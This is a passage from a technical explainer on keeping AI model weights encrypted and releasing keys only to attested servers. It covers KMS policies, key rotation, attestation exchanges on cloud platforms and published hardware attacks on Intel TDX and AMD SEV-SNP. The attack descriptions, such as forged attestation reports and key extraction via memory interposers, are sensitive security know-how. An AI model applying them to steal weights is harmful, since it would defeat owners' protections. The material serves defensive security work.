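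Some cloud services let customers keep the wrapping key in an HSM outside the provider's data centers. The *External Key Store Proxy API Specification* describes AWS's version, in which the cloud KMS forwards requests to the customer's HSM. The customer can then refuse requests that the cloud policy would allow. But if the HSM approves everything AWS forwards, the policy edit works as before. The cloud service also still holds the plaintext data key in memory briefly, so this arrangement doesn't fully exclude the provider.

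Logs help the owner discover an attack. AWS records both the use and the management of keys, so the thief's policy edit, the unwrap request and the second edit should all leave entries. The owner can also compare the number of unwrap requests with the number of server starts. If 100 servers started this week and the KMS unwrapped the data key 101 times, somebody should investigate the extra request. Logs are reliable only if the thief can't alter them. RAND calls for records that users can add to but not edit at its second security level. It recommends hardware protection at the fourth, such as a one-way link that carries the records to a separate network.

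An alarm still comes too late to take back the data key. The log records only requests to the KMS, so it won't show a thief copying the data key from a server that obtained it legitimately.

### What RAND and governments ask for

RAND's five security levels describe what it would take to stop increasingly capable attackers. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures below it. These are the main requirements for keys and the places where weights and keys meet:

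| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2 | All keys are in a key management system, and using a decryption key requires authentication |
| 4 | The key that encrypts the weights originates in a TEE and exists only there, and the code in the TEE cannot output it |
| 5 | A lost key cannot be recovered by any other route |
| 5, for production | The weights themselves, as well as the keys, exist only inside HSM-like devices built for AI |

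In the usual arrangement, an outside KMS sends the data key to a server that has proved what software it is running, so the key also exists outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that levels 4 and 5 effectively require a KMS inside the TEE.

At level 5, RAND rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key that protects the weights or access to them. Without such emergency ("break-glass") access, accidentally losing a key could make the model unrecoverable. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so few owners would accept that risk with only one copy. They could keep several encrypted copies with unrelated keys, although each extra copy is another target.

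The HSM-like devices would support only inference and limited fine-tuning, with no command to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and said level 5 was not yet achievable. It also specified a tamper-proof enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake, since that standard has only four levels. The experts RAND interviewed agreed on its lower security levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought RAND's level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

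Government guidance from the same year is less demanding. NSA wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, for organizations that run AI systems developed by someone else. The document advises them to encrypt weights in storage and keep the keys in an HSM for decryption on demand. For archived releases, it recommends storing the keys in a vault or HSM, away from the encrypted model, so that a thief can't get both from one place. It also recommends requiring two people for any access to the weights.

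The guidance lists an HSM as one possible place to store the weights themselves. Ordinary HSMs store keys and other small secrets, so the 1 TB model would need something closer to RAND's proposed device. The recommendation to keep keys in an HSM is much easier to follow, and a cloud KMS backed by HSMs arguably satisfies it. An organization could therefore follow that recommendation and still be vulnerable to the policy edit, unless it also applied the two-person rule to the key policy.

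The task force that Thiergart co-leads has since started turning RAND's level 5 into detailed controls. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) extend dual authorization to important operations on the keys as well as the weights. They want technology to enforce this, either by splitting knowledge of a key between people or by requiring several approvals, because they argue that private companies can't vet employees thoroughly enough to trust any one of them against a determined state.

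The draft also calls for a secure component inside each accelerator to store encryption keys where the host computer cannot read them. The weights could then stay encrypted until they reached the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want AI labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Rotation and revocation

Regularly replacing, or rotating, keys may add very little security with a cloud KMS, though many security policies require it. When AWS rotates a wrapping key, it keeps the old versions and can still decrypt with them. AWS says in its guidance that rotation adds no security benefit and exists mainly to help customers meet regulations.

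Rewrapping the data key with a new wrapping key goes further, and takes little work even for a hundred models. The owner then has to disable the old wrapping key, because a thief may have kept the old wrapped copy and could still ask the KMS to unwrap it.

Replacing the data key means re-encrypting the terabyte of weights. At the decryption speed that Zhu and colleagues measured, and assuming that encryption is equally fast, one processor core would take about six minutes. Distributing the result is more work, because if a hundred servers keep local copies, they have to download 100 TB between them. The machine that re-encrypts the model also holds plaintext weights while it works, so a careless rotation could expose them.

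Re-encrypting the weights under a new data key helps if a thief has the old key but hasn't yet copied the ciphertext, provided the owner deletes every old copy. Using a separate data key for each region or customer lets the owner identify which copy leaked and re-encrypt only that one, but it doesn't reduce the damage from a leak, since any one of the keys opens a full copy of the same model.

Revocation has a similar limit. According to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*, a disabled wrapping key becomes unusable almost immediately, but data protected with it is unaffected until a service needs that key again. For example, an encrypted disk attached to a running server keeps working because the server already has the data key (AWS, *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*).

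Suppose the owner learns at 10:00 that attackers control a rented data center, and immediately disables the wrapping key. Servers that start after 10:00 can't decrypt the model. A server that loaded it at 9:00 still has plaintext weights in accelerator memory, so it can keep running without the KMS. To stop it, the owner has to shut it down or rely on its software to erase the weights. Fortanix says its product revokes the key and terminates the workload when a server no longer matches its approved state. Only the termination would affect the server that loaded the model at 9:00.

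The owner also has to withdraw permission from old software. If engineers replace a flawed inference server but forget to remove the old version from the key policy, an attacker can start the old version, let it obtain the data key legitimately, and exploit the flaw to take control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

When the owner retires a model, they can permanently revoke access by deleting the wrapping key. This makes every wrapped copy of the data key useless, including copies in forgotten backups, but it doesn't affect anyone who already has the data key or the plaintext weights.

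### Keeping the key service offline

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Suppose a model runs on one machine that restarts twice a week, and the KMS is online for ten minutes each time. An attacker can reach it for 20 minutes a week, or 0.2% of the time. But with a hundred machines that each restart once a day at different times, the KMS would be online for almost 17 hours a day.

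An owner can disconnect a KMS on its own premises, but not one run by a cloud provider. The owner can disable a cloud key between restarts instead, but a thief with the administrator account could enable it again. Keeping the KMS offline therefore works best when the owner runs it and someone has to connect it by hand.

The drawback is that every restart and every additional server depends on the key service. Servers that have loaded the model keep running during an outage, so the owner may not notice the problem until demand rises or a machine fails. A power cut would be worse, because every server would need the key at once. An attacker who can't steal the model might disable the key to take the model offline.

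Camunda, which hosts workflow software, lets customers control the key. According to its *Key state behavior*, if the key is disabled, the customer's system becomes inaccessible and may freeze. If the key is permanently deleted, Camunda cannot recover the data. RAND accepts outages at level 5, where owners must follow security rules even if the service is down. Most commercial services would want a compromise between security and availability.

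One compromise is to let servers cache the data key so they can reload the weights after a crash without contacting the KMS. This slows revocation and lets an attacker who breaks into a server steal the key, which is much smaller than the model. RAND's example of a limit on outgoing data at level 4 is 5% of the size of the weights per year, which for the 1 TB model is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second. At that rate, an attacker would need 20 years to send out the weights but only a fiftieth of a second to send out the data key. The attacker could then use the key to decrypt a copy of the ciphertext stolen from storage.

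Leases put a time limit on the cache. The KMS might let a server use the data key for 24 hours, with a renewal every 12 hours. The server can then keep working through a KMS outage of at least 12 hours, and the owner can stop a server that runs the approved software within a day by refusing to renew. But the data key doesn't expire. The lease works only because the approved software erases the key when the lease ends, so an attacker who has copied the key can keep using it.

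The owner can also run replicas of the KMS in different places, so that a server can use whichever one is available, but then a thief needs to compromise only one of them. If two services must each contribute a share of the key, a thief has to compromise both, but the server also has to reach both.

A third possibility is to split the key so that any two of three services can restore it. This method, called Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key as the starting height of a straight line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by a randomly chosen 3 at each step, the three services receive 10, 13 and 16, the heights at the first three steps. Any two of these points are enough to draw the line and find the 7, but a line from any starting height could pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

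To compare these arrangements, suppose a thief has a 1% chance of compromising any one service in a year, each service is offline 1% of the time, and these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Thief gets the key | Server can't get the key |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 1% | 1% |
| Two replicas, either is enough | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two shares, both needed | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.03% |

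The last arrangement improves both security and availability, but it requires running three services. The advantage depends on the services being independent. If the same administrator can change the policy on all three, one stolen account is again enough to get the key.

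## Releasing the key only to a server that proves what it runs

Credentials show which account a server runs under, but not what software it is running. A service called a key broker checks attestation evidence of that software before it releases the data key. The broker may be part of the KMS, or it may be a separate service that calls the KMS to unwrap the key after checking the evidence.

### The exchange, message by message

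When the 1 TB model starts on its eight-GPU server, the broker and the server's confidential VM go through roughly these steps:

1. The VM asks the broker for the data key.
2. The broker replies with a nonce. Here this means 32 random bytes that nobody could have predicted, valid for one request and a short time.
3. The VM generates a new key pair for this request. The private key never leaves protected memory.
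4. The VM hashes the nonce together with the new public key and gives the result to the CPU. The CPU signs a report containing this hash, the measurements of the software, the firmware version and a flag that shows whether debugging is on.
5. Each of the eight GPUs signs a report containing the same nonce and the measurements of its own firmware.
6. The VM sends the broker the nine reports, the new public key and the manufacturers' certificates for the signing keys.
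7. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, including whether a manufacturer has revoked any of them. It recomputes the hash and compares the measurements with its reference values, which are the ones approved in advance.
8. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key with the new public key and sends it to the VM.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a short-lived public key in the same way in their reference design, and so does AWS KMS. When a request includes an attestation document, KMS encrypts its response with the public key in that document.

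| Part of the evidence | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Resending evidence recorded earlier |
| Public key in the signed report | Substituting the attacker's public key for the VM's |
| Software measurements | Running an altered inference server |
| Debug flag | Starting approved software in a mode that lets the host read its memory |
| Firmware version | Using a processor with a known, unpatched flaw |
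| Certificates and revocation status | Simulating a TEE in software, or using a signing key that the manufacturer has withdrawn |
| GPU reports | Loading the weights into an unprotected GPU |

The data center's operator carries all these messages, so it can try to replace the VM's public key with its own. The broker would then refuse to release the data key, because the hash it computes wouldn't match the one in the CPU's report. The operator could instead forward the nonce to an approved server elsewhere and pass on that server's evidence. The broker would accept this evidence but encrypt the data key to the approved server, so the operator couldn't read it.

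The nonce protects against a server that was compromised after it attested. Suppose a server attests on Monday, and on Tuesday an attacker breaks in and steals the private key from that exchange. Without a nonce, the attacker could resend Monday's evidence on Wednesday, receive the encrypted data key for a model released that morning, and decrypt that key with the stolen private key.

The broker needs to check for debug mode separately because, on some processors, the measurement stays the same when the operator turns debugging on. A broker that compares only measurements would then release the key to a VM that runs the approved software but whose memory the operator can read.

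### NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a twelve-step procedure that uses this exchange to run a developer's model on a customer's machines. The procedure uses Kubernetes, a system that assigns programs to the machines in a cluster and packages each program as a pod of one or more containers. Pods on one machine normally share an operating system, but in NVIDIA's design a program called Kata Containers starts each pod in its own confidential VM.

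The first six steps come before the exchange. The model provider builds and signs the software image (step 1), then encrypts the model and writes the release policy (step 2). The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register the reference values (step 3), and the operator prepares the machines (step 4). Kubernetes assigns the pod to a machine (step 5), and Kata starts it there in a measured VM (step 6).

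Inside the VM, the Confidential Data Hub then requests the key (7), and the Attestation Agent gets the nonce and collects evidence about the CPU, GPU, VM, workload, runtime policy and identity (8). The Key Broker Service validates the evidence with a separate Attestation Service (9) and sends the key over a secure channel (10). The inference server can now read the model (11) and start accepting requests (12).

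Between steps 9 and 10, a VM that passes attestation receives a token and uses it to request the key, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The broker fetches the key from a backend such as a key management service (KMS). The Attestation Service may also forward evidence to the hardware manufacturers' own verification services.

The operator controls Kubernetes and can send the pod to any machine. If that machine has no TEE, the pod can start, but the broker will refuse to release the key, so the provider doesn't have to trust Kubernetes to schedule the pod on the right machine.

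Step 3 is harder for the provider to accept, because the operator helps register the fingerprints that the broker checks the operator's machines against. An operator that could add any fingerprint to the list could approve an altered inference server. The provider therefore needs to control the list or sign each entry, for the same reason that it has to control who edits the key policy.

In *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, NVIDIA also expects deployers to test five cases that must "fail closed", meaning the system refuses to proceed: a modified VM image, a GPU outside confidential-computing mode, expired verification data, the wrong Kubernetes runtime setting and an attempt to open a command session in the pod. These tests are worth repeating after each update because a broker that releases keys too freely otherwise appears to work normally. The template leaves backup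 brokers and the connection to an external KMS to the operator, although every restart depends on them.

### Why CPU and GPU evidence belong together

The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the model runs, so CPU evidence alone is not enough. If the operator leaves one GPU out of confidential-computing mode, the CPU still reports the approved software, the broker releases the key, and the VM copies 125 GB of weights into memory that the host may be able to read. Checking only the GPU is also not enough, because a correctly configured GPU could be attached to an ordinary VM, where an administrator can copy the weights from host memory on their way to the GPU.

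Intel (2026) describes GPU-only attestation as incomplete because the GPU relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between them.

Even if the CPU and GPU reports are all valid, the broker could release the key to an unsafe server if the reports come from different machines. An operator with two servers could combine the CPU report from server A with GPU reports from server B. The broker would then release the key to the VM on A, which would load the weights into A's unprotected GPUs. Requiring the same nonce in every report excludes old reports but doesn't prevent this attack, because the operator could forward the nonce to B.

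The software in the VM has to prevent this. It should collect the GPU reports itself and send weights only over an encrypted channel to the GPUs that signed them. The broker can rely on this because the CPU report identifies the software. The VM can also include a hash of the GPU reports in the data that the CPU signs, so that nobody can swap the reports on the way to the broker. In the version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for ordinary confidential VMs, the VM collects CPU, GPU and software evidence bound to one nonce.

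Intel sells a service that verifies the CPU report, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, and returns the results in a single signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and Intel lists the B200 as supported, so the server in the example would need one request. For each GPU, the token records whether debugging is disabled, whether the nonce matches, and whether the firmware and driver match NVIDIA's reference values. It also contains an overall result, which covers only the GPUs in the request. A policy for this server should therefore also check that the token covers eight GPUs, each with a different serial identity.

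The GPUs in such a server exchange data through switches, which may also need checking. NVIDIA extends attestation to the four switches in its eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* shows how an owner can write a policy that applies to a list with one entry for each GPU and switch.

With combined evidence, starting a model also depends on NVIDIA's service. If that service is down, Intel issues no token, and if it is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that avoids the live call for each attestation, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

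### One policy and three servers

A release policy for the example might look like this. The fingerprint is the approved one from the first section, and the firmware numbers are invented.

```
release the data key only if ALL of these are true:
    nonce is the one just sent, unused, under 60 seconds old
    CPU signature is valid and no certificate is revoked
    CPU report contains the hash of this nonce and public key
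    CPU debug mode = off
    CPU firmware version >= 12
    software image = 7a3f
    number of different GPUs = 8
    for every GPU:
        signature is valid and contains this nonce
        confidential-computing mode = on
        firmware is on the approved list
otherwise refuse
```

Three servers now request the key. They differ only in their CPU firmware and software image.

| Condition | Correct server | Old firmware | Changed image |
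|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce, signatures and hash | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| CPU firmware at least 12 | 12: pass | 11: fail | 12: pass |
| Image 7a3f | 7a3f: pass | 7a3f: pass | c019: fail |
| Debug mode and GPUs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Release | Refuse | Refuse |

The broker withholds the key from the second server because someone could exploit a flaw in firmware 11 to read the VM's memory, even though the server runs the right software and may never have been attacked. The operator can update the firmware and try again without involving the owner.

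The change on the third server could be code that steals the weights or a harmless correction to an error message. A fingerprint doesn't show how much changed, so the owner has to inspect the new image and decide whether to add c019 to the policy.

A rule such as "refuse if GPU mode = off" can be weaker than the one above, because a server that sends no GPU report has no mode to compare and might pass. It is safer to list what must be present and refuse everything else.

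The firmware rule sets a minimum version, while the image rule requires an exact value. The minimum lets the operator install version 13 without waiting for the owner, but it also means the owner accepts firmware that nobody has tested with this server. The image rule cannot use a minimum unless the owner also puts a version number in the evidence, because software images have no natural order.

### What the cloud services can check

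Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer key release based on attestation, but their policies cover different things.

| | AWS KMS | Azure Secure Key Release | Google Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Hashes of an enclave image or of a machine's boot measurements | For Intel SGX, the enclave's hash or signer; for containers, a hash of their configuration policy | Container hash or signing key, command arguments and environment variables |
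| Machine | Boot measurements | Type of TEE, Azure compliance and VM identity | Type of TEE, debug status, age of the base image, project and zone |
| GPU state | No condition | None in Microsoft's examples | Mode, model, driver and firmware version of one H100 |

AWS began with Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments inside its rented machines. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains how a KMS policy can require the hash of the enclave's image, called PCR0, or other measurements such as that of its kernel. AWS (2025) later introduced attestation for whole machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips. The owner can make the KMS require a measurement of the machine image's entire contents. This measurement covers the GPU driver if it is in the image, but AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* lists no condition for the GPU's own mode or firmware.

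An attestation condition in AWS's KMS restricts only the policy statement that contains it. If the owner creates a key without writing a policy, the default policy gives the account full access, including permission to decrypt, and lets the account grant that access to its users. If the owner then adds a statement for the approved image but leaves the default in place, users who have been granted that access can still decrypt with the key without attestation.

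A leftover test rule can also release the key to a server that hasn't proved what it runs. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a vendor's tutorial, starts with a debug enclave and a policy that requires a PCR0 of all zeros. Enclaves in debug mode report zeros whatever they run, so if the owner forgets to remove this rule, any debug enclave using the permitted account role can get the key. Anjuna tells readers never to give debug enclaves access to production secrets.

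Azure's key release policies check claims in a token from Microsoft's attestation service, using comparisons such as "equals" and "greater". Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes one that accepts any Azure-compliant confidential VM on genuine AMD hardware. The caller also needs permission to release the key, but this policy doesn't check which inference software the VM runs. Another example adds the identity of a particular VM, but still doesn't check the software running in it. The container example is closer to what a model owner needs because it requires a specific hash of the containers' configuration.

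Azure's service releases the stored key itself, so it works only with keys the owner has marked as exportable. If that key wraps the data keys of several models, a server that receives it for one model can also unwrap the other models' data keys. An owner can avoid this by using a separate exportable key for each model.

Google's policies can specify the software in the most detail. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes how the owner can require a particular container and check that the operator hasn't changed its command or environment variables. The second check is useful because the same inference program might write weights to disk if someone started it with a different option.

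Google is also the only one of the three with a documented GPU condition. The GPU's protected mode can be "on", "off" or "devtools", which behaves like "on" but disables the security. A policy has to require "on", since a check that the mode isn't "off" would accept "devtools". According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, this value attests only to the GPU driver. The service also supports only a single H100, whose 80 GB of memory is too small for the 1 TB model.

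None of these three policy systems, as documented, can express the GPU conditions in the example policy. The owner could run a broker that accepts combined evidence, as NVIDIA and Intel describe. Alternatively, the approved image could contain a program that checks all eight GPUs and requests the key only if they pass. The cloud policy would then need to name only the image. But the GPU rules would be part of the image, so withdrawing a flawed GPU firmware version may require a new image on every server.

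### Where reference values come from

The fingerprint 7a3f is useful only if the owner knows what software it represents. The simplest way to know is to calculate it during the build. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, Amazon's tools do this when they create a machine image, hashing all of its applications, code and boot process. Whoever controls the build could still add something before the fingerprint is calculated.

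This is a problem when the parties distrust each other. The customer can't be sure that an image built by the model owner doesn't copy prompts, and the owner can't be sure that an image built by the operator doesn't copy weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving all parties the source code and using a reproducible build, which turns the same source into the same bytes every time. The customer can then build the image independently and check that they also get 7a3f.

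Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image, because a different timestamp in one file would change the fingerprint. If the parties can't make the build reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or relying on an image that a third party has built and checked.

Another option is to record approved software in a log that outsiders can inspect. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype on Intel TDX and H100 hardware, combines CPU and GPU attestation with a tamper-proof software log. Such a log makes it harder to approve a bad image secretly, but it doesn't prevent someone from approving one.

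Hardware manufacturers supply the expected measurements for their own firmware. NVIDIA publishes them in signed manifests, and its service compares each GPU's report with them. An owner can check a manifest's signature but generally can't rebuild the firmware. The security company CENSUS tested early Google machines with Intel TDX and H100s and found that the attestation flows worked but depended on some firmware that outsiders couldn't independently verify.

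A VM's measurement may also leave out the workload itself. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a Kubernetes system in which one confidential VM runs several pods. The measurement covers only what is present when the VM starts, and the containers arrive later, so two pods running different programs have the same attestation and either could obtain the other's secrets. The company solves this by adding the container's identity to the evidence, so that a different image, or the same image with different arguments, doesn't receive the key. NVIDIA's design separates the pods by giving each its own VM, but the evidence must still include the workload image.

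### Retiring an old image

The owner has to withdraw a flawed image from the policy, but removing its fingerprint immediately may stop the service. Suppose a hundred servers run the flawed image, 7a3f, and the corrected image has the fingerprint b582. If the owner replaces 7a3f with b582 in the policy, running servers continue, but any that restart with the old image can't load the model. Owners usually approve both images, move the servers to the new one, and then remove 7a3f. AWS logs the attested measurements, so the owner can see which image received the key in each request. Once only b582 appears in the logs, no server appears to need 7a3f, and the owner can easily forget to remove it.

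Policies based on signatures make it even easier to forget to revoke approval for old software. Google lets an owner approve every container signed with a certain key, so the owner can release updates without editing the policy, but the old containers still have valid signatures. AWS recommends that KMS policies check the measurements PCR4 and PCR12 for an ordinary boot, or PCR7 for Secure Boot. By convention, PCR7 records the Secure Boot settings and signing certificates rather than the particular image, so an older image signed with the same certificate may still pass.

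Google uses labels to try to retire its base images automatically. An image keeps the label "LATEST" for about a month and "STABLE" for about six months, while an image that is only "USABLE" is no longer supported. Google recommends that policies require STABLE. Requiring LATEST would be stricter, but a server could lose its access during a long run because Google released a newer image.

The six-month limit isn't fully in force yet, because Google will only start removing the STABLE label from expired images on April 1, 2027. Until then, an image released in January 2026 could pass the recommended check many months after its support ended, although Google can remove the label earlier for a critical vulnerability. These labels cover only Google's base image, so the owner still has to retire old versions of the inference container.

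Requiring the STABLE label also excludes debug images, which have no support labels. NCC Group (2025), a security company, warned after a review that customers might not realize this. If they left out the check when giving Google workloads access to AWS resources, a debug image could access those resources.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these systems has its own policy language, so an owner who sends a model to several customers may have to write the same conditions several times. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a proposed common format, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite.

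The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence that the broker must require. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. The exchange is similar to the one described above, with a single-use challenge, CPU evidence, GPU evidence where the policy requires it, and a new public key that ties the result to one VM.

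In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that the server has to renew its authorization at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. As with the leases in the previous section, this depends on the server's software doing what it should, and Siddique notes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

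The broker must also be set in advance to enforce a particular manifest. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, an attacker could submit an old one that still lists a flawed image as approved. OPAQUE's example prevents this by configuring the broker to accept only a manifest with a specific identity.

Siddique ran the example with two measurements. The broker released the key for the approved one and withheld it for the other because that measurement wasn't on the manifest's list. The test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, covering signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. OPAQUE's toolkit passes all of them.

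These tests show that the toolkit makes the intended decisions when given the intended inputs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server in one Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. It loads no weights and uses no TEE. The test suite checks CPU evidence against artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation article describes the suite as a self-test, with no independent certification.

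OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It reports that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is good evidence that the build is reproducible. None of the reported runs used an eight-GPU server like the one in the example, where the broker would have to check all the GPUs together.

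Pogorelec points out that if an attacker has extracted the signing key from a processor, no key broker can distinguish the attacker's signatures from genuine ones.

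## How far attestation evidence can be trusted

A key broker uses signed reports to decide whether to release a key, so it can be no more reliable than those reports. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted the signing key from a genuine Intel processor and got other genuine processors to sign false measurements. In either case, a broker that followed the example policy exactly could have released the data key.

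### What a valid signature establishes

When a broker accepts a CPU report containing the fingerprint 7a3f, it has confirmed that the report was signed with a key certified by the manufacturer. The owner would have to assume several more things to conclude that the weights will be safe.

An attestation report can be trusted only if no one has copied the signing key out of the chip, because the manufacturer's certificate would also validate reports signed with a stolen copy. The measurement in the report must also be correct. The chip signs the value it recorded when the VM started, so an attacker who can change that value gets a false report with a genuine signature.

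*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, stresses that even a true measurement only identifies the software and doesn't show that the code is correct. If image 7a3f has a bug that lets a carefully written request read the server's memory, a user could extract weights by sending one. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the things its design doesn't protect against.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. A server in a guarded data center and the same model of server in someone's garage produce equally valid evidence.

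Finally, the owner has to trust the manufacturer. For AMD, according to the primer, this means trusting that the silicon has no backdoors, the root keys are stored safely, the certificates are authentic, and the security firmware has no exploitable flaws. Several of the recent attacks show that the last condition is hard to meet.

### A signing key outside its chip

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules. This defeats a cold boot attack, since the modules contain only ciphertext. It gives less protection against someone who watches the memory while the machine is running.

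Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, recovered the attestation key of an Intel machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They observed the machine's encrypted memory traffic with an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This allows an observer to recognize repeated values and gradually work out what some of them are.

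An attacker with the attestation key could sign a report for any software, even on a computer with no TEE. The equipment for the attack cost under $1,000 second-hand, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

This is serious for key release because the attacker needs only one supported processor, perhaps bought second-hand, and doesn't have to go near the owner's servers. The attacker's report contains the broker's nonce, the approved fingerprint and the attacker's own public key, so the broker encrypts the data key with that public key and the attacker can decrypt it. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Xeon processors, the same generation as those in the DGX B200.

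The GPU checks may not help if the CPU report is forged. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a GPU in a different computer. The approved software in the VM normally prevents this by collecting the GPU reports itself, but that software isn't running when the CPU report is forged.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM, rather than the processor's attestation key. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't hide the electrical signals on the memory bus. A data key in the VM's memory might be exposed in a similar way.

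### Genuine keys and false measurements

The TEE.fail device only observed memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built with $159 in parts, that interferes with the traffic by dropping selected writes to memory. The encryption keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee that it is current. If a program replaces a 3 with a 5 and the write is lost, the processor later reads the encrypted 3, decrypts it without an error and continues.

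According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier interposers that altered memory, such as Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. DDRop works at full speed on the DDR5 memory in current servers. The attacker needs control of the host software and one brief visit to install the device, and can then do the rest in software.

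De Meulemeester and colleagues, who work at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, demonstrated two results on Intel TDX that matter for weights:

- They switched a running VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original state. Its attestation status didn't change. A server could therefore obtain the data key honestly and lose it an hour later.
- They made a VM of their own report the measurement of a trusted one. The broker would release the data key directly to the attacker's software.

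TDX has an optional, stronger memory-integrity mode that prevents the first result but not the second. The team also interfered with VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, but demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel.

*Mior* (2026), from ETH Zurich, describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that uses only software. The attack leaves part of the processor's memory protection uninitialized at startup. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory, or give a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one. The attacker has to control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, as the operator of an eight-GPU server does.

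The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that all 1,000 attempts to read and write a VM's memory succeeded. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected.

Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, is a side-channel attack that recovers data left in the processor's cache. The researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To make this easier, they modified the VM to pause while the key was exposed, but they say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the VM. Skyfall works without forging attestation evidence, so the broker could release the data key to the right software on a genuine machine and the host could still read it.

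| Attack | Processors tested | Access and cost | Consequence for key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon, fifth generation; AMD Zen 5 | Physical access and host control; under $1,000 | On Intel, forged reports from any computer |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit and host control; $159 in parts | On Intel, false measurements, or theft after release |
| Mior | AMD Zen 5 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | False measurements, or theft after release |
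| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor | Theft after release |

### Firmware updates and revocation

Manufacturers respond to flaws like Mior and Skyfall with updates that raise the firmware's version number, and the owner then raises the minimum version in the release policy. This works only if a machine with old firmware can't falsely report the new version.

AMD prevents this by using a different signing key for each version. To get the starting value for each key, the processor hashes a secret root value, more times for older versions. With three versions, for example, it hashes the root once for version 3, twice for version 2 and three times for version 1. Anyone who steals version 2's value can hash it again to get version 1's, but can't reverse the hash to get version 3's, so the stolen value is useless once the policy requires version 3.

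The scheme fails if the root value leaks, because anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host and its firmware storage, but no physical access. An attacker with the root value could sign a report for firmware that the machine has never run, so requiring a minimum firmware version gives no protection on these processors.

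AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But AMD's earlier fix relied on the versioned keys to reveal machines that still ran the vulnerable firmware, and an attacker can now calculate those keys. An owner can configure the broker to refuse all Milan processors, since AMD's certificates identify the product line.

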